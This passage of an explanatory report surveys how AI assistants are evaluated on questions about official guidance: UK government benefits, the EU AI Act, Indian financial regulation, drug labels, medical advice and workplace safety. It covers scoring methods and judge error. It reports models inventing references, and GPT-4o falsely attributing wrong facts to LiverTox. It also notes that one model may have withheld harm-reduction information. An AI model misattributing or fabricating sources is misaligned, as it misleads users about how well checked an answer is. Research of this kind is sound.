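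Testers should set each fact's weight separately for each question, because what counts as a complete answer depends on who is asking. The £100,000 limit, for example, would get a low weight in a question from a parent with an income of £30,000. Testers should also record how much irrelevant material an answer contains, so that assistants gain nothing by listing every exception.

### What CitizenQuery-UK found

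CitizenQuery-UK contains 22,066 question-answer pairs in 16 subject areas. A team led from the Open Data Institute collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and used Qwen 2.5 72B, an openly available model, to write the questions and reference answers. To make the questions sound natural, the team drew on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. Each question comes with an imagined asker, and the tested model also receives that person's age, region, education and income.

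Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, but some poor reference answers remain. One published example tells an employer that a refund usually arrives "within 3 weeks, but it can take up to 10 days". A model that gave the correct time could lose marks for not matching it.

Eleven models answered questions closed-book. Seven answered 7,355 questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, split the answers into claims and judged them. Most of the models now have successors.

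| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Standard deviation | Declined (%) | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
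| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

"Extra claims" is the number of claims in the answer minus the number of facts in the reference (K′ − K). Llama 3.1 8B, which came third, judged its own answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured them.

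The means are well below the medians because some answers scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2's figures are close to what we would see if about one answer in seven scored zero and the rest scored 0.95. These very low scores matter more to a member of the public than the average does, because a confident reply gives no sign of whether it is one of the bad ones. But some of them may be the judge's mistakes. An answer scores zero only if the judge finds no support for any of its claims, which would be surprising for a reply on the right subject.

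The models almost never refused to answer. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate is clearly above that error rate. The software also counted a reply as a refusal if the reply only corrected a mistaken assumption. Refusals received no F1 score, so a test of false premises would need a different rule.

In a second run, the researchers included three sample answers in the instructions. Mean F1 then ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. Six models made fewer claims than before, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute based its finding that more concise answers were less accurate on this result. However, the formula may explain part of the drop, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to raise S, and therefore recall, even if every claim is true.

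### Can a high score go with 16 extra claims?

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean F1, 0.87, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that it made an average of 16.6 more claims than the reference contained.

Reference answers averaged 499 characters, or about 80 words. Suppose one of them holds ten facts, so that Claude's answer makes about 27 claims. If each fact could support only one claim, at most ten claims would count. Precision would be 10/26.6 = 0.38 and recall would be 1, which gives an F1 of 0.55. In general, the best possible score would be

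F1 = 2K / (2K + 16.6).

For this to reach 0.87, the reference would have to hold about 57 facts, or one for every nine characters.

The judge must therefore have accepted many more claims than there were facts. Even with perfect recall, an F1 of 0.87 requires a precision of 0.77, so ten reference facts would have to support about 21 of the 27 claims. A few very long answers could inflate the average number of extra claims, but ChatGPT 5.2 shows the same pattern, with 14 extra claims and a median F1 of 0.96.

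One possible explanation is that the software split the models' answers more finely than the reference answers. In a human check, it produced two or three more items per text than people did. The researchers argue that the extra items cancel out because both texts were split the same way. They may not cancel out when a long reply has tables and a summary, which can state one fact several times. The researchers found repeated and loosely related material in the longest answers.

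The judge may also have accepted claims that sounded plausible but weren't in the reference. When Jafari and colleagues compared long answers on other subjects with retrieved evidence, "not supported" was the largest category for every model and data set. Their tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that the judge was too lenient here. Majithia and colleagues report "only minor variance" between the judge's decisions and people's, but give no error rate for this step.

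A tester could tell the two explanations apart by having the judge name the reference fact behind each accepted claim and having a person check a sample. If many claims point to the same fact, the cause is that claims were split too finely or repeated. If the named fact doesn't support the claim, the judge is too lenient. Until someone does this, a mean F1 of 0.87 doesn't show that 87% of the model's statements were correct, or that the model seldom left out an important condition.

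### Expert criteria and the EU AI Act challenge

Experts can also write a short checklist for each question. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, did this for 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act. Each checklist had up to five criteria. The loose score is the percentage of all criteria met, and the strict score is the percentage of questions with every criterion met. If the childcare question had one criterion for each fact, the incomplete answer would meet five of the six, which would count towards the loose score but not the strict one.

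The German company regenold contacted about 50 organisations and individuals, and five of them entered specialist assistants. The researchers compared these with three general systems, two of which used GPT-5.5. No entrant saw the test questions beforehand. In the harder version, each question followed a long conversation, and a simulated user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. Only the answer after this objection counted.

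| System | Type | Strict score, single question (%) | Strict score, after objection (%) | Answer conciseness (%) | Citation conciseness (%) | Overall score, single question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | Specialist | 89.1 | 86.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 92 |
| Ansvar AI | Specialist | 90.3 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 57.5 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 with RAG | General | 89.4 | 89.1 | 67.2 | 53.2 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | General | 89.1 | 84.8 | 67.9 | 52.3 | 83 |
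| Antifragile AI | Specialist | 81.2 | 80.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 76 |
| Unnamed search-based model | General | 70.9 | 76.7 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 71 |
| Anonymous company | Specialist | 80.6 | 85.2 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 65 |
| Anonymous university lab | Specialist | 62.7 | 61.8 | 74.1 | 68.2 | 61 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, including the loose score, correct citations, tone and speed. The conciseness figures are for single questions.

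Two specialist systems beat all the general ones overall, mainly because their answers were shorter and had fewer unnecessary citations. That is useful to a lawyer who must check every reference, but the specialists were hardly more accurate. On single questions, the strict scores of the top four systems were within 1.2 points of each other, or about one question. After the objection, GPT-5.5 with RAG had the highest strict score. Tone was no guide to accuracy, since 99% of the tone judgments were passes.

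The objection did less damage than the researchers expected. Some weaker systems improved, apparently because it gave them a chance to correct a poor first answer.

Strict scores also depend on how many criteria the author writes for each question. If an assistant meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 95% of questions with one criterion but only 77% of those with five. Questions that the authors rated hard averaged 3.7 criteria, against 1.8 for easy ones, and assistants failed them almost twice as often. After adjusting for the number of criteria, the researchers found no significant link between difficulty and correctness.

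Criteria can reflect the preferences of the annotators who write them. One question asked whether an AI system that only structures data or removes duplicates, for a use on the Act's high-risk list, is itself high-risk. The annotator wanted a clear "no", and 45 of the judge's 48 verdicts were fails, often because the answer began "not necessarily". The researchers concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A more serious failure occurred on a question about what an organisation must do when a high-risk system may present a risk. In 30 of 48 verdicts, the judge found that the answer omitted how serious the risk must be before the duty applies.

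A checklist can miss false statements that its author didn't anticipate. An answer that meets every criterion but also includes a made-up exemption could still get full marks for correctness.

The reference answers follow the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. Amendments took effect on 27 July, before the tests ended in mid-August, so a system that searched the web could have found the newer rules and lost marks for using them.

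### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

When the correct answer is a number or a short phrase, software can compare a model's answer with the reference without a judge. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters. His benchmark, IndiaFinBench, has 406 questions based on documents from India's securities regulator and central bank. Twelve models received the relevant passage with each question.

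Pall scored the same answers in three ways. The first, a strict rule, accepted an exact match, a close match in wording or the same set of numbers. In the second, a small Microsoft model, phi4-mini, judged the answers. The third accepted an answer if either of the first two did. All three used the same simple check for yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Strict rule (%) | Rank | Judge (%) | Rank | Either (%) |
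|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 | 1 | 89.7 | 9 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 3 | 88.7 | 10 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8 | 6 | 87.2 | 12 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 10 | 94.8 | 1 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 | 12 | 92.4 | 7 | 98.0 |

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the strict rule and the judge was −0.27. Twelve models are too few to show that the rankings are truly opposed, but a high rank in one did not predict a high rank in the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under the strict rule and tied for first under the third rule, because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers it reviewed that the strict rule had rejected.

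Both scoring methods make mistakes. A strict rule can reject a correct amount because the reply shows its working or formats the units differently. It can also accept a wrong answer, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but may leave the wording a close match. For each model, the judge rejected between 3% and 14% of the answers that the strict rule had accepted. Accepting every answer that passes either method can only raise scores, and it keeps the wrong answers that each method accepts.

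To see which judge to believe, Pall reviewed 174 answers on which phi4-mini disagreed with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. He sided with Gemini on 57% of them and with phi4-mini on the rest. The disputed answers included ten from DeepSeek that the strict rule had failed but phi4-mini had accepted, and Pall thought seven of the ten were wrong. Disputed answers are unusually hard, so most of the 93 reversals may still have been correct, but DeepSeek's tie for first place is doubtful.

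Under the strict rule, all twelve models got the same 143 questions right and the same five wrong. These 148 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, can't help anyone choose between the models. They may still be worth keeping to check that a new version hasn't lost something basic.

### Checking a model judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, a tester should have qualified people mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of marks gives the judge's sensitivity, also called recall (the share of correct answers it accepts), and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

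A judge can agree with people on a high percentage of verdicts and still be useless. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people on 90% of them and catches no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this case and shows that having the judge grade more answers doesn't remove the uncertainty about its error rates.

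For FDARxBench, three people marked 19 answers to one-section questions, and their majority view served as the standard. The judge had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.67, which implies that it rejected all seven wrong answers but accepted only eight of the 12 correct ones. It therefore seems too strict, so the published accuracy scores may be too low.

To correct a score, one multiplies it by precision to remove the wrongly accepted answers, then divides by recall to add back the wrongly rejected ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 with the full label, so its corrected accuracy would be

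0.54 × 1.0 / 0.67 = 0.81.

The same correction to its passage-supplied score gives

0.82 × 1.0 / 0.67 = 1.22 (1.23 with unrounded recall),

which is impossible, because accuracy can't be higher than 1. If the judge accepted no wrong answers in that run, its recall there must have been at least 0.82.

The judge accepted eight of the 12 correct answers, but 12 is too few to estimate its recall precisely. The result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.86. The human graders also disagreed on four of the 19 answers. On the 15 where they were unanimous, the judge accepted eight of nine correct answers, and using that recall would lower GPT-5.2's full-label accuracy from 0.81 to 0.61. Recall may also differ between runs, because a model with the whole label can add true details that the reference answer lacks.

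Precision depends on how many of the sampled answers were correct, so it may not carry over to another assistant. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use specificity instead:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a specificity of 1, this again gives 0.81 for GPT-5.2. Their method also gives a margin of error that allows for the small human sample, which runs from about 0.50 to 1 for these 19 answers.

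An imperfect judge also makes assistants' scores more alike. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right half the time then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The gap between their scores is 24 points, although the real gap in accuracy is 40.

With such a judge and a true accuracy of 80%, 200 human-marked answers, half of them correct, would still leave a margin of error of about eight points either way. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that 48 human-checked answers per condition were too few for a precise corrected score. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide which kind to collect more of.

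The EU AI Act judge did better in its human check. A reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions, including 26 from cases where the judge had failed an answer or given different verdicts across runs. But only 35 of the 50 were about correctness, and full agreement on those doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 8%. The top four systems' strict scores on single questions differed by much less than that.

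## Testing answers about medicines and health

The three main standards for testing health answers are an exam key, doctors' judgment and a named text. An assistant can do well by one and badly by another.

### NOHARM

At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) turned 100 of these exchanges into test cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. The figures here come from the expanded 2026 version of the paper.

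Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and 3 or less means the doctor should not. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

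A model judge then compared each answer with the list. It agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78). Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for five actions, and omitting all of them would be one severe error, one moderate error and three mild ones. The total weight is 24 + 8 + 3 = 35. A plan that misses only the most important action has a weighted recall of 11/35 = 0.31, while a plan that misses only one action with a weight of 1 gets 34/35 = 0.97.

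In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

The main comparison covers 20 recent models and four clinical products that search medical articles and guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had advice that could lead to severe harm if a doctor followed it as a complete plan. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

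For comparison, the researchers calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. That harm could only come from omissions, so each of these cases must include at least one step that would be dangerous to miss. If four-fifths of the weakest model's severe errors were omissions, and each was in a different case, it missed such a step in about 20 of those 37 cases. Following the model's advice still looks better than doing nothing, but the average over all 100 cases makes its advice seem safer than it is for the patients who most need help.

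The four clinical products had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. Searching medical sources may not be why they did better, because the products' makers have probably also written careful instructions for giving medical advice. When the researchers asked every system for a complete answer, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, but the clinical products as a group still did better than the four best general models.

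The researchers also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past. Every model did worse on the variants. Testers can do the same with questions about official guidance, for example by adding an irrelevant fact to a question about a drug label and checking that the answer stays the same. They should also test the product that people use. When the NOHARM team typed cases into clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than when it ran cases through the developers' interfaces, although the two rounds took place at different times.

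The NOHARM percentages don't apply directly to a patient who asks about a medicine. Doctors wrote the original questions and included test results and medical histories that a patient might leave out. Answers were compared with the opinions of specialists, mostly from academic hospitals, and not with an official text. The judge often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The researchers describe the harm rates as indicators for these cases, not as estimates of how often patients would come to harm.

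Doctors still make omissions when they have a good assistant. In a randomised study by the same team, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional references alone, but they left out many of its good suggestions and scored below many AI systems working alone.

Omissions also vary by subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores what an answer leaves out from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most harmful. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 over nine scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky practice less dangerous), with a 4 on one of them, and 0.7 over ten scenarios from another group. Claude Opus averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups. GPT-5.2 may have scored worse on harm reduction because it held back information on sensitive subjects. Most scores are based on a single answer per scenario, so small differences between models mean little.

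### Questions from the public

Tiller, Marcon and colleagues tested chatbots on questions that ordinary people might ask, and published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers classed an answer as "problematic" if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

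Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers. They found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. The chatbots declined to answer only two questions.

The wording of the questions had a large effect. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Assuming half the questions were open-ended, 32% of their answers were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which often had one correct answer. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" prompts a chatbot to recommend something, whereas "Does 5G cause cancer?" mostly requires it to know the scientific consensus. Questions that can be answered from an official text are more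 like the closed ones.

The result is weak evidence about current assistants. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, and Gemini 2.0 among the versions tested. The researchers also chose wording that would push the chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledge that this may have made such answers seem more common than they are.

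Two other tests found fewer dangerous answers. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* adds that the researchers rated more answers problematic, from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share of "bad" answers from the same chatbot could therefore be reported as 5% or 22%, depending on whether it counts unsafe or problematic answers.

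The other test used newer models on a narrower subject, an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no answer from any chatbot met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so one with a true error rate of up to about a quarter could still have made no errors in this test.

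### Links to stem-cell clinics

An answer can also be harmful because of where it sends the reader. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran the queries from five cities in Canada, the United States, Britain and France.

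The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, about nine per answer. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit businesses that sell treatments to consumers, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53 |
| Gemini | 28 |
| ChatGPT | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 8 |
| Claude | 4 |
| Grok | 0.8 |

The wide range shows that the problem is avoidable, since all six chatbots answered the same questions and could have found many of the same pages. A chatbot's ranking also depends on what the test measures. Grok had the smallest share of commercial links in this test, but in the *BMJ Open* test an older version gave highly problematic answers more often than expected by chance.

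About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism that does not involve stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, and believe the clinics published pages on stem cells only to appear in related search results.

The study counted links but did not grade the answers, so it doesn't show how many chatbots recommended an unproven treatment. A chatbot might cite a clinic's page while warning against it. Even so, a parent who follows the link reaches a sales page. Simon Fraser University reports that many of the businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

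One remedy is to score sources before the model reads them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) rates each kind of source for medical questions from 1 to 5. Official bodies and research papers get 5, news 3, companies 2, and forums, wikis and blogs 1. A builder who required at least 3 would exclude the clinics. But the scale gives the same score to a drug's label and a research paper about the drug, although only the label is authoritative on the approved dose. A fixed score also can't reflect a change at the source, so the CDC would still get 5 after rewriting its page on vaccines and autism.

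### Does supplying trusted text help?

LiverTox is a US government database that describes how more than 1,300 medicines can damage the liver. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) split its entries into 8,759 passages. When a question named a drug, their software searched only that drug's entry and gave the model the five best passages.

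They wrote 25 questions and tested six set-ups. Four models received the passages. GPT-4o also answered twice without them, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to refer only to LiverTox. Three liver specialists, who were not told which model had written each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and conciseness.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
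|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with passages | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| Claude 3 Opus with passages | 4.40 | 4.10 | 4.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with passages | 4.30 | 3.98 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B with passages | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o, told to use LiverTox | 3.24 | 3.36 | 3.82 |

The passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost a full point. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored slightly higher with the passages than GPT-4o did without them. Telling GPT-4o to use LiverTox without supplying the text did not help. The model began answers with "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave wrong information. For example, it put the epilepsy drug phenytoin in category C for the likelihood of liver damage, but LiverTox puts it in category A, which is for well-known causes. This may be worse than an ordinary error, because the named source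 makes the answer look checked.

The hepatologists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers based on passages, but the study counted any statement that wasn't in LiverTox as a hallucination, even a true one from another source. That definition is reasonable for testing whether an assistant keeps to its text, but it exaggerates how often the models without passages were medically wrong. The answers based on passages also cited sections of LiverTox, and if the graders saw the citations, they could have guessed which answers came from the new system.

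The questions were also easy to search for. They used generic drug names and covered well-documented medicines, and the search found relevant passages for all 25. Patients are more likely to type brand names, which the researchers did not test. Completeness was lower than accuracy in all four set-ups with passages, so the answers still left out information in LiverTox.

Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a cancer care study, *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*. They built an assistant on 26 entries about herbs and supplements from a database at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They asked it and nine general models the same five questions about each supplement, including whether it interacts with other drugs. The reviewers did not know which system had written each answer.

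| Measure | Assistant with the database (%) | Best general model on that measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3 | 61.5 |
| Complete | 84.6 | 88.5 |
| Concise | 100 | 65.4 |

The assistant gained 31 points in correctness but did not improve in completeness. Completeness differed by one supplement, 22 of 26 against 23, which is not significant.

The general models were already old when the researchers chose them in April 2025, so the 31-point gain probably overstates the advantage over current models. Some ratings are also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, tied for the best general model on both correctness and completeness, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave complete answers for at most one of the 26 supplements. The length or style of the answers may have affected the ratings as much as the models' knowledge did.

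*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a commercial course for the US pharmacists' licensing exam. Without help, the models scored between 46% (two small models) and 92% (GPT-5). The researchers then tested five of the models with up to 200 words of drug information for each question.

| Model | Without drug information (%) | With it (%) |
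|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 67 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 84 |

Some correct answers on a multiple-choice test may be guesses. With four options, a model that can answer 28% of the questions and guesses the rest would be expected to score 46%, because 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.46. On the same assumption, a score of 67% corresponds to being able to answer 56%. The information may therefore have doubled the number of questions that Llama 3.1 could answer without guessing.

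It isn't clear how much of this gain came from trusted text. OpenAI's o3, which scored 89% by itself, picked out the key terms in each question. Medical Chat, a specialised AI system that scored 85% on the same exam, then supplied the information. None of the five models reached 85% even with this help, so they may just have been passing on some of the stronger systems' answers. Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They didn't test the extra text on the four systems that had scored 85% or more without help, where it might have made little difference.

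A label could prevent some of the mistakes. Several models confused Tavist, an allergy medicine that contains clemastine, with Tavist ND, which contains loratadine. Others used the wrong formula or mixed up units when calculating a dose, and supplying a passage may not fix those errors.

### When the supplied text has no answer

In these three studies, the supplied text usually contained what the model needed. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when it doesn't. In June 2026, they asked five models to rate the risk of liver damage from 47 drugs. Each model answered both without any sources and from a packet of summaries of medical papers. For 38 of the drugs, the packet had no direct evidence about liver damage.

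| Model | Declined closed-book, 38 drugs without evidence in the packet (%) | Gave a definite risk level from the packet, 9 drugs with evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3 | 25.9 |

With the packet, every model declined to rate any of the 38 drugs. The instructions required this, so the result doesn't show that the models recognised the gap in the evidence themselves. The rule didn't make them decline when there was evidence, although Qwen usually called the risk uncertain.

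In closed-book tests, all five models confidently gave low-risk ratings to some drugs that reference databases link to liver damage. With the packet and the rule, they gave only one such answer in total. The closed-book answers were not necessarily bad, however. When two experts reviewed 24 low-risk ratings, one found all of them reasonable. The other objected to three, including one that gave the blood-pressure drug aliskiren a risk score of zero and described its liver safety too confidently.

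The search that produced the packets was a more serious weakness. When the researchers looked again in the same database of papers, they found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the packets had covered only 9 of the 14 drugs for which the search could have found evidence. An assistant that followed the rule would have declined to rate the other five, and its user would have had no way to know that the evidence existed. In such cases, an assistant can say "I found no reports of liver damage in the sources I searched", but not "this drug doesn't harm the liver".

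The packets also left out product labels. A public assistant should search labels first, because a warning there may answer the question without the need to weigh research papers.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

Chatbots can give inaccurate references, including some that don't exist. In the *BMJ Open* test, none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references. Later models still made up references in the comparison on rosacea, a common skin condition. The share of made-up references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so a low count of made-up references would be weak evidence of its reliability.

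An answer may cite a real, relevant page that doesn't support what the answer says. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks for this by using a model to compare the facts, numbers and dates in an answer with the cited page. It tested 14 models on general research questions, not health, but the same check would work for answers that cite a drug label.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical answers that contain word-for-word quotations. It uses two measures. Citation coverage is the share of claim-making sentences that have a citation. The claim support rate is the share of sentences with a genuine quotation whose claims the quotation fully supports. A more lenient version also counts partial support.

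Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gives genuine quotations for eight of them. Six quotations fully support their claims, one gives partial support and one gives none. Coverage is 8/10, or 80%, the strict support rate is 6/8, or 75%, and the lenient rate is 7/8, or about 88%. But only six of the ten claims, or 60%, have full support. Testers should report this figure too, because a model can raise its support rate by giving quotations only for its safest statements.

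A doctor's review of one system, Evidotes, shows that a claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Evidotes finds research and personal stories related to patient experiences that its users have read about online. *Evidotes* (2026) reports that the doctor checked 70 claims, including 20 whose citations software had flagged as invalid. The doctor found 69 medically accurate and none potentially harmful. Among the 50 claims whose citations had passed the software's check, the quoted source directly supported 43. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources, so no single quotation could fully support them.

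Citation checks don't show whether the source was a good choice, because a clinic's sales page may fully support the claim that its treatment works. Like other claim-by-claim checks, they also miss information that the answer leaves out.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5 scored 92% on the pharmacy exam. Xiong and colleagues tested ten models on drug labels, and the best scored 56% when given the whole label. The two tests used different models and questions, but the tasks also differ in ways that would produce a gap even for the same model.

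Tests might cover the interaction between Zorvolex and warfarin in different ways. An exam question might list four medicines, and the model only has to pick out warfarin as the one that can cause problems when taken with Zorvolex. A doctor's rubric might apply to the case of a patient who takes warfarin and has a painful knee. The model then has to mention the interaction without being given a hint, and it loses marks if it doesn't also recommend monitoring. A test based on the label might include a question about what dose the patient can take, and require both the 35 mg figure and the warning about warfarin.

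| | Exam question | Physician rubric | Check against official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The exam's answer key | Experts' ratings of possible actions | A passage in a current document |
| Main difficulty | Choosing between given options | Thinking of everything important | Finding and reporting the exact rule |
| Omissions | Seldom count | Count, often heavily | Count if the reference answer includes them |
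| Typical unfair mark | Credit for a lucky guess | A penalty for a step the answer only implied | A penalty for a true statement from elsewhere |

The two tests also score answers differently. NOHARM counts a case as potentially harmful if the advice contains even one severe error, while the pharmacy exam scores one choice per question. A model could therefore get 92% of single facts right and still leave out something important in a large share of complicated cases.

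The standards can also conflict. A physician panel could approve a doctor's advice to take eight Tylenol caplets a day, while a check based only on the label's usual limit would fail it. An assistant could repeat a label perfectly and still fail a rubric because it didn't tell someone with yellowing skin to get medical help at once.

The check against the text is the most relevant of the three for a public assistant that answers from drug labels, because the builder can trace each failure to a missing or misread passage. But some of the test questions should describe symptoms for which the label is the wrong source.

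## Testing answers about workplace exposure and safety

Workplace safety is the least tested of the three fields, and most published results are for models that have since been replaced. Tests on exposure limits are especially rare. Researchers have mostly studied related tasks, such as summarising a regulation, passing a certification exam or copying information from a chemical's safety data sheet. These studies show where an assistant is likely to go wrong on an exposure question, but none measures how often current assistants misquote a limit.

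### An early test on two OSHA standards

*How Good Are Chatbots at Summarizing OEHS Regulations?* (Rutkowski, 2024) describes a small test that risk scientist Benjamin Roberts presented in May 2024 at AIHA Connect, a conference for workplace-hygiene specialists. His team tested ChatGPT 3.5 and several versions of Meta's Llama, using uploaded PDFs of OSHA's standards on noise and on silica, a mineral dust that damages the lungs. Four reviewers graded the answers on a four-point scale.

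| Chatbot | Average score, noise | Average score, silica |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.15 | 3.64 |
| Llama versions | 1.67 to 2.27 | 2.00 to 2.86 |

One question was how long employees can work in 95 decibels of noise. ChatGPT had been given the standard, which allows four hours, but its long reply never answered the question. ChatGPT must have failed to find the figure or to use it. The PDF may also have lost the layout of the table.

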